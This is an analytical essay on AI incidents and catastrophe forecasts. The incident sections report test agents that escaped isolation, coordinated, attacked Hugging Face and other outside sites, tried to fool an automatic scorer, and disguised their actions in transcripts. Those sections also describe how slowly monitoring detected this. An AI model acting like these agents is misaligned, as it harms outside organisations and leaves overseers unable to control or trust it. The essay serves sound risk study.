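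The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of AISI's test runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity.

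The rise could mean that Astra is more inclined to overstep, or that it is better at completing the attacks it attempts. The 6.3% does not include failed attempts. Tests that count only completed attacks can therefore make a less capable model look better behaved than it is.

In a separate AISI study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%), according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. With so few runs, the underlying rate could easily be as low as 5% or as high as 14%.

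### Whether present systems could escape control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control. It also reported that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision, and had become better at telling tests from real use.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment built to isolate them and worked together for days on something nobody had asked for. This weakens the February conclusion but doesn't overturn it. OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening, but once it did, it stopped the agents within a day or so.

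### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them (at most 6%) exchanged messages. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

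According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Many of the AI systems had impossible tasks and were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some already had the answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

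Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the company's own systems on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week earlier, without anyone at OpenAI stopping it. Many of the agents' runs had stopped on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The recovery shows that people could stop the agents once they noticed them, but not that they would have noticed in time if the agents had been doing something worse.

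### Other incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that software released by one of the models ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic traced the incidents to misconfigured tests that had left the models connected to the internet. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered and changed another company's systems after an outside testing firm mistakenly gave the model internet access. Google also traced an incident to a misconfigured test.

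In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian government health site. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the target as "an Australian national healthcare database", which suggests patients' records. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, describes it as the statistics reporting service of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If Carlson is right, the incident was much less serious than the headlines implied, since a statistics service normally provides totals, such as the number of claims for a type of treatment. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI notified four Australian government bodies about its agents' activity.

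In the most recent case, in October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. They were to obtain the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems from a benchmark owned by Epoch AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that about 40 agents probed Epoch's live website for confidential information. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

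### How much was human error

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google began with the ordinary mistake of leaving open a connection that should have been closed. A model told to attack a practice target, and accidentally connected to the real internet, may have been carrying out its instructions in the wrong place, like a soldier handed live ammunition for an exercise. Human error explains how the model reached a real company, and perhaps most of what it did there.

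Human error also accounts for much of what happened at OpenAI. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what that meant. They closed off the route that the agents had used and let the tests resume. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an alert in June had not stopped the evaluation either. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

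In James Reason's terms, the unsolvable tasks and weakened safeguards were latent conditions, much like Uber's decision to put one person in each test car. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff also missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack an entirely predictable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper supervision, according to Jovem Pan's *Califórnia processa OpenAI após 80 incidentes de cibersegurança*. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI rejected the accusation and said all large developers face such risks.

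Nolan (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German wiki, and that it confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

But human error doesn't explain everything the agents did. In earlier accidents, machines followed their programming in situations the programmers had not thought through. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because its programmers had written it to. Nobody instructed OpenAI's agents to divide up work, take on goals from one another or attack a company unrelated to their tasks. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and joined in anyway.

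The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were misleading in places because agents had disguised what they were doing. All the cases they saw were small in scale, but this is a new problem for investigators, who have always relied on physical evidence and recorded data because the machines involved don't falsify such evidence, though a car's data recorder, for example, may be missing or broken.

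The Trajectory Labs case does not fit either description neatly. The researchers were testing how far agents would go with an impossible task, three months after the July incident had shown that such tasks were part of the danger. They left the agents able to reach the real website, which was a human mistake and less excusable than OpenAI's.

### The harm so far

Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents. OpenAI said the July events did not affect its customers' data, although agents in another incident posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The affected companies and agencies had to investigate, replace passwords and clean up their sites, and nobody has added up the cost.

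At the 2025 rate, about 600 people died on American roads and about 19,000 worldwide during the six days from 8 to 13 July. Road accidents have so far caused far more harm than advanced AI.

Advanced AI has probably harmed some individuals. Families in the United States have sued the chatbot companies OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives, some of them teenagers, to kill themselves. Even if every allegation were true, the known cases would amount to fewer deaths than occur on American roads in a day. But coroners have no standard way to record a chatbot's role in a death, so nobody knows how many cases there are.

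### What incident totals count

The best-known public list of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Its third and fourth entries are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, which most people would call accidents of ordinary automation. A count of the deaths in the database would therefore include 346 people killed by a flight control system that used no machine learning.

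Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Over about the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from 100 million to 300 million, so incidents grew much more slowly than ChatGPT use. The increase may also partly reflect more reporting rather than greater danger, because journalists had become more interested in AI and the database depends largely on what they publish.

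Some lists of AI incidents set a low standard of proof. One entry in Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* relies on a security consultant's televised account of an attack on a company he didn't name. Bureau of AI says that nobody has independently verified his account, but a simple count of entries would still include it.

Official reporting channels are stricter but cover fewer kinds of incidents. In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency began investigating what *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes as the first reported breach of personal data by an AI agent. European law requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data, whatever caused them, but those reports would not include an agent breaking into a system that held no personal data. The Next Web suggested that Europe's separate reporting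 rules for AI may not cover the model behind most of the July attack, a model OpenAI never meant to release.

Totals for the autumn of 2026 show how much depends on the unit of counting.

| Total | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cross, September | Known cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| At least 80 | California's attorney general, November | Cyber incidents alleged against OpenAI |
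| More than 100 | OpenAI, for notices sent to 26 September | Organisations it had notified |
| Tens of thousands | Mills, September | Episodes that OpenAI, Anthropic and researchers were investigating |

The largest figure comes from unnamed sources cited in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report. Many of those episodes came from tests in which staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and most caused no known harm. The companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 30,000 episodes, the rate would be 10% for 300,000 runs and 1% for 3 million. Neither company has published the numbers needed to calculate the actual rate, and some of the episodes happened outside tests.

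The totals will also grow for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for signs of unauthorised activity, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A company may find more incidents only because it is searching harder, as the NTSB found with crash reports from carmakers.

### From near misses to disasters

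In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers still dispute his numbers, but many accept the idea behind them. If near misses and disasters have the same causes and only luck separates them, then reducing near misses will reduce disasters, and counting near misses shows how much danger there is before anyone dies. The 85 close encounters near Reagan National Airport were this kind of evidence, since a few seconds' difference in timing could have turned any of them into a collision.

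The reasoning fails when disasters have different causes from minor accidents. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. Managers had been counting slips, cuts and similar injuries, which are a poor guide to whether a tower of flammable liquid will overflow.

It also fails when people treat a near miss as a success, since luck rather than the defences may have prevented an accident. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on several shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster, and each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. In experiments, Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people who learned of earlier near misses took greater risks than people who had not.

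In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the July attack called it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one people would get. Some at OpenAI think it was a one-off, because the test was unusual and controls have since improved. Both views depend on a judgement about how incidents like this one lead to disasters. Road safety analysts can compare near-crashes with crashes, but advanced AI has had many possible near misses and no catastrophes to compare them with.

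The counts are weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe, because the upper limit given by the rule of three depends on what is counted. If each of the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI notified represents one incident that could have become a catastrophe and didn't, the chance per incident could still be as high as 3%. If each of the tens of thousands of episodes counts instead, say 30,000, the upper limit falls to 1 in 10,000, which is 300 times lower. Both calculations assume that future incidents will resemble past ones.

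We can learn more from a near miss about the defences that failed than about the probability of disaster. Whether or not the agents could have done something catastrophic, the July attack showed that staff at a leading company could see the signs without understanding them, and that its monitoring could take more than a week to raise the alarm. Better security would help, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt it will be enough as agents become more capable. If later agents also get better at hiding what they do, a year with fewer known incidents than 2026 might be more dangerous.

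Learning from a near miss also requires a proper investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which let them read more than a thousand transcripts but could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They had too much material to analyse without AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They acknowledged considering whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but stood by their conclusions. The NTSB also needed Ford's help to read data from Ford's cars, but Ford could not edit the NTSB's findings.

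METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, re-create the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They could then remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour disappears, much as Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash kept the operator's mistake but changed the car.

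## Expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Investigators can explain how an AI agent got out of a test, but they can't say how likely a later agent is to cause a catastrophe, so people mostly ask experts for estimates. In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

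### Putting a number on something that has never happened

When an event has happened before, forecasters usually start with how often it has happened. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people within ten years. They counted four in the past century: Covid, HIV/AIDS and the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. Starting the count in 1918 to include the Spanish flu would give five pandemics in 106 years and raise the answer to about 38%. The forecasters then used their judgement to make their own estimates, from 10% to 30%, and combined them into 22%, about a third lower than the 33.5% based on the historical record.

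No AI catastrophe has happened, so forecasters can't calculate its probability from past cases. They can use the record of something similar, such as earlier technologies, but the estimate then depends on which comparison they choose. They can also split the event into steps and multiply the probabilities. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that companies build AI capable of overpowering people this century, 30% that people then lose control of it, 20% that they can't regain control, and 10% that this kills at least a tenth of humanity. The result is about 0.5%. A forecaster who is a little more worried at every step, and gives 90%, 50%, 35% and 20%, gets about 3%, more than six times as much.

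A probability like this expresses a degree of belief. Someone who says 5% is as confident that the event will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of twenty. Other people can check such beliefs only across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 5% to hundreds of different events, about one in twenty should happen. A forecaster whose predicted events happen about as often as forecast is "well calibrated". A single forecast of a catastrophe can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

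Experts can disagree widely when they have no record of past cases to base an estimate on. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low, and some said too little is known to estimate it.

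### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted number comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About half of them (1,321) gave a probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The others answered slightly different versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

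The median is the middle answer, while a minority of very high answers pulls up the mean. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would have the same median (5%) and mean (16.2%). "Researchers think there is a 5% chance" is therefore a poor summary, because many of them gave very different answers.

AI Impacts published the next edition of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so they did not know about the break-ins described in the last section. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% for the same question, double the 2023 figure, and a mean of 18.3%.

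The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred researchers had moved from that group to an answer below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

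Despite concern about catastrophe, researchers did not agree on what to do. Asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

### Experts and superforecasters

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict. The tournament brought together specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. Participants estimated, among other things, the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

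The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg column, gives the panel's overall medians.

| Median chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
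| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In 2022 the experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', even though the two groups had months to try to persuade each other. In 2026 it was about twice the superforecasters'. This doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried, since the 2026 panel was a different group and the institute may have recruited it differently. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though the later forecast covered four fewer years.

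The panel also gave forecasts for two scenarios, in which AI progresses slowly or rapidly up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for a catastrophe of that size from any cause, including war and disease, was 15%.

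Those two figures, 10% and 15%, depend on what people count as caused by AI. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so widely involved that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the older dangers as separate. If a government launched nuclear missiles after a faulty AI warning, the first group could attribute the deaths to AI and the second to nuclear weapons. One panellist thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths would involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Such a catastrophe would be partly a case of human error, and forecasters who attributed it to AI would be choosing one cause among several, as crash investigators do when they pick one critical reason.

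Lowering the threshold changes the forecasts far more. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and less often transport accidents. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a roughly 15% chance of one by 2031.

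*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, is much more alarming about the same few years. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" could mean $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, which is fewer than the WHO attributes to road accidents each year. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, which would lower that figure, and the losses might build up gradually instead of coming from one event. Even so, it is hard to believe that both groups of experts are well calibrated.

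### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by University College London researchers. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large online archive, and analysed 4,260 responses collected between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The researchers deliberately did not ask for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and they sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

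No single worry dominated the answers. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of them, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, which is the source of the widely quoted 3%. That share depends on how the researchers drew the categories, since they counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together, the three categories came up in at most 8.4% of answers, and in fewer if some answers fell into more than one.

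These results don't contradict AI Impacts' median, because 5% is a probability and 3% is a share of people. If 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction or something similar, but 97 of them worry more about misinformation or jobs, which AI is already affecting, the median is 5% and the share naming existential risk is 3%. The share would be the same if those 97 thought extinction impossible. Similarly, a survey of people's greatest worry would not reveal that an American's lifetime chance of dying on the road is a little under 1%, which is high for a single danger.

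AI Impacts' respondents also worried more about everyday harms. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents in the two surveys gave similar answers to similar questions.

It is still odd to believe that humanity has a one-in-twenty chance of ending and worry most about deepfakes. People may not worry in proportion to how bad an outcome would be, or they may think extinction is too far away or too far beyond their control to dwell on. They may also not mean 5% literally, and choose it as a polite way of saying that extinction is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Neither survey's results show which explanation is right, and the last would be a serious problem for anyone who uses the 5% to calculate how much to spend on prevention.

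O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their survey supports the view that most AI researchers have ordinary worries about AI. It doesn't support the recommendation by itself, because people can be unworried about a serious danger, as most of the drivers in earlier sections were.

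### Objections to the surveys

Critics complain that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is vague. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Headlines that report the 5% as the chance that AI kills everyone are therefore wrong. Critics also complain that the question has no deadline. Grace replies that in 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about only the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

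Another objection is that most people invited to these surveys do not respond. About 15% answered in 2023 and 10% in the following edition. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started their survey, and the responses they analysed come to about 4% of invitations. Grace cites a review of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggested that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations should expect about 10%.

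A low response rate matters only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Grace's invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not danger, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50. Of those who answered any question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Her best evidence against a skewed sample is that people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which can't be the work of campaigners worried about extinction.

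However, this reply relies on people who have hardly considered the matter to show that the number doesn't come only from activists. Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject may still guess well, but the guess carries little of the authority that "AI researchers say" suggests.

Selection can make a large difference to survey results when nobody guards against it. Organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk asked their audience a similar question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. Those people chose to attend, so the figure is a poor guide to what anyone else thinks. Selection may instead lower the estimates in AI Impacts' sample, since people who build a career in AI tend to be optimistic about it. According to Portfolio, the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

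The most damaging problem with these forecasts is that they depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers about catastrophe from AI in general, and others only about catastrophe from "human inability to control" AI. The median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the narrower one, although the general question covers everything in the narrower one. Researchers' forecasts of AI progress vary even more with wording. Portfolio reports that in the survey's latest edition they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

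The institute behind the tournament found a still larger effect. It gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace replies that this result has been found only once, and that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Rounding can't explain the gap, as she says, but people may have no fixed number in mind and take a cue from the question. If so, the percentage scale is also a cue, like the lightning example.

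Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a more political objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea of extinction. Half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before AI Impacts mentioned extinction. This order addresses the effect on respondents, but not the effect of the headlines on everyone else.

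Grace calls the survey numbers rough estimates and doesn't claim that they are reliable, which is more modest than the headlines. Her main argument is that they matter because people used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and because any policy, including doing nothing, already depends on someone's guess. The surveys support both points, but they don't show whether the true risk is nearer to 5% or to 0.05%.

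*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models learned from text that people wrote, quite possibly including reports of the earlier surveys, so their agreement is not independent evidence, and their 10% estimate may simply repeat the earlier results.

### How forecasters have done on nearer questions

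Forecasters have a track record on AI progress but not on human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so the results don't show which group to believe about 2100.

Both groups were too cautious in their forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the scores that language models later achieved on three standard tests.

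| Test | Probability experts gave to the result | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Experts gave each of these results less than an even chance, and superforecasters gave them about half the experts' probability or less. The same advances in language models raised all three scores, so the three misses are something like one large mistake about the speed of progress.

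Forecasters have since raised their expectations, but perhaps not enough. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted METR's time horizon for 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, slightly more than double in about eight months. METR's 50% horizon had more than quadrupled in a similar period before that, between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

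Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. They gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to complete tasks that take people eight hours, with an 80% success rate, while experts gave the same odds for 2030. Experts also differ greatly among themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

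The median expert on the panel thought catastrophe five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If progress is faster than these experts expected, then to be consistent they would have to raise their overall estimate towards the 10% they gave for rapid progress. Other people need not accept that figure, and faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more danger. A model that scores better on a mathematics test may be no harder to control, and better AI could also improve defences.

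### Probabilities in aviation certification

Engineers who certify airliners also put probabilities on accidents that have never happened. Under the FAA's guidance, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it occurs on average no more than about once per billion flight hours. No single fault may be enough to cause it. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate among an assumed 100 or so possible failures this serious gives a limit of one per billion hours for each.

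No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft has three pumps and can fly with one, and records show that this type of pump fails once in 10,000 hours. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a trillion (10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000), well within the limit. The pump's failure rate is measured, and the rest is arithmetic plus an assumption of independence. Engineers then look for anything that could break that assumption, such as a fire that reaches all three pumps or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each.

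Certification still relies partly on judgement. Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so engineers don't normally calculate a failure rate for programming errors and instead require more rigorous development for the most critical software. They must also make assumptions about pilots, and a sensor's low failure rate can't make up for a wrong one, such as Boeing's assumption about how fast 737 MAX crews would react.

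Flight records then show whether the calculation was right. If engineers certify a failure as one in a billion per flight hour and the true rate is one in a million, an aircraft type that flies two million hours a year will have about two such failures a year. The regulator will learn of the thousandfold error quickly, though only after people have died, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can also be expressed as a chance per hour, the unit used for aviation safety limits. The superforecasters' 0.1% chance between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 is about one in 40 million per hour. That is 25 times the aviation limit for a single failure, and the event would kill more than 800 million people instead of a few hundred. The comparison is a fair reason to take even the lower forecasts seriously. But the 0.1% is not based on measured failure rates for parts such as a pump,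 and there is no fleet whose record would show within a year that the true figure was a thousand times higher or lower.

AI developers could measure some parts of the risk, such as how often isolation fails in tests, how often monitoring misses an agent that breaks the rules, and how long staff take to respond. Multiplying those rates would be less reliable than multiplying the failure rates of pumps, because an agent that gets past the isolation may also be the one most able to avoid the monitoring.

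## Calculating how much to spend on each risk

Economists who compare different kinds of risk usually convert each into expected deaths. To decide how much to spend, they also need to assign a monetary value to preventing one death.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments call this price the value of a statistical life, the sum they are willing to spend to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) puts it at $14.2 million. If 10,000 people each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from a faulty product, one of them will die on average, so a recall that removes the fault is worth up to $14.2 million, or $1,420 a person. The figure is not the price of any particular person's life.

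The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on how much extra employers pay for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to be safer. The American figure rises with prices and incomes and was $9.1 million in 2012.

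The dollar value placed on a life is also partly a convention. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped a doubled value for children's lives, although nothing about children had changed, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The method also gives lower values where people have less money to spend on safety, and most road deaths happen in poorer countries. A total in dollars may therefore give less weight to the death of a motorcyclist in Kenya than to that of a driver in Texas, while a count of expected deaths treats them equally.

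### The break-even probability

WHO estimates that 1.16 million people died on the world's roads in 2025, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion. An event that killed everyone would match the road toll in expected deaths if its annual probability were 1.16 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.014%. This is about 1 in 7,000, the same as an average person's chance of dying on the road in a year. With the Global Burden of Disease study's higher toll of 1.34 million, the probability would be about 0.016%.

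| Yearly chance of an event that kills everyone | Expected deaths a year | Compared with road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 71 times as many |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 7 times as many |
| 0.014% | 1.16 million | the same |
| 0.001% | 82,000 | 7% as many |
| 0.0001% | 8,200 | 0.7% as many |

Expert forecasts imply expected deaths above or below the road toll, depending on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If AI researchers' median answer of 5% meant extinction within a century, the annual risk would be about 0.05%, or 4.1 million expected deaths a year, three and a half times the road toll. But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth, expected deaths would be about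 550,000 a year, half the road toll. If it killed everyone, they would be nearly five times the road toll.

These calculations count only people alive now, but extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Counting one future generation of the same size halves the break-even probability to 0.007%. Each further generation lowers it again, until almost any chance of extinction outweighs all the road deaths in the world.

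### What the next dollar buys

How much to spend on a risk depends on how many deaths the next dollar would prevent, not on the size of the risk. Spending money on prevention would be pointless if a danger killed a million people a year and nobody could do anything about it. But if a $1 million repair would end a danger that killed ten people a year, the repair would be a bargain.

Analysts can estimate the cost and effect of some road safety measures fairly well. In 2024 NHTSA required carmakers to fit all new cars and light trucks with automatic emergency braking that meets a stricter standard. It projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The blog Safe Autonomy (2024) quotes the government's estimate that the rule would cost between $550,000 and $680,000 per "equivalent life" saved, a measure that counts injuries as fractions of a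 death. The government valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so the estimated cost was about a twentieth of what it was willing to pay.

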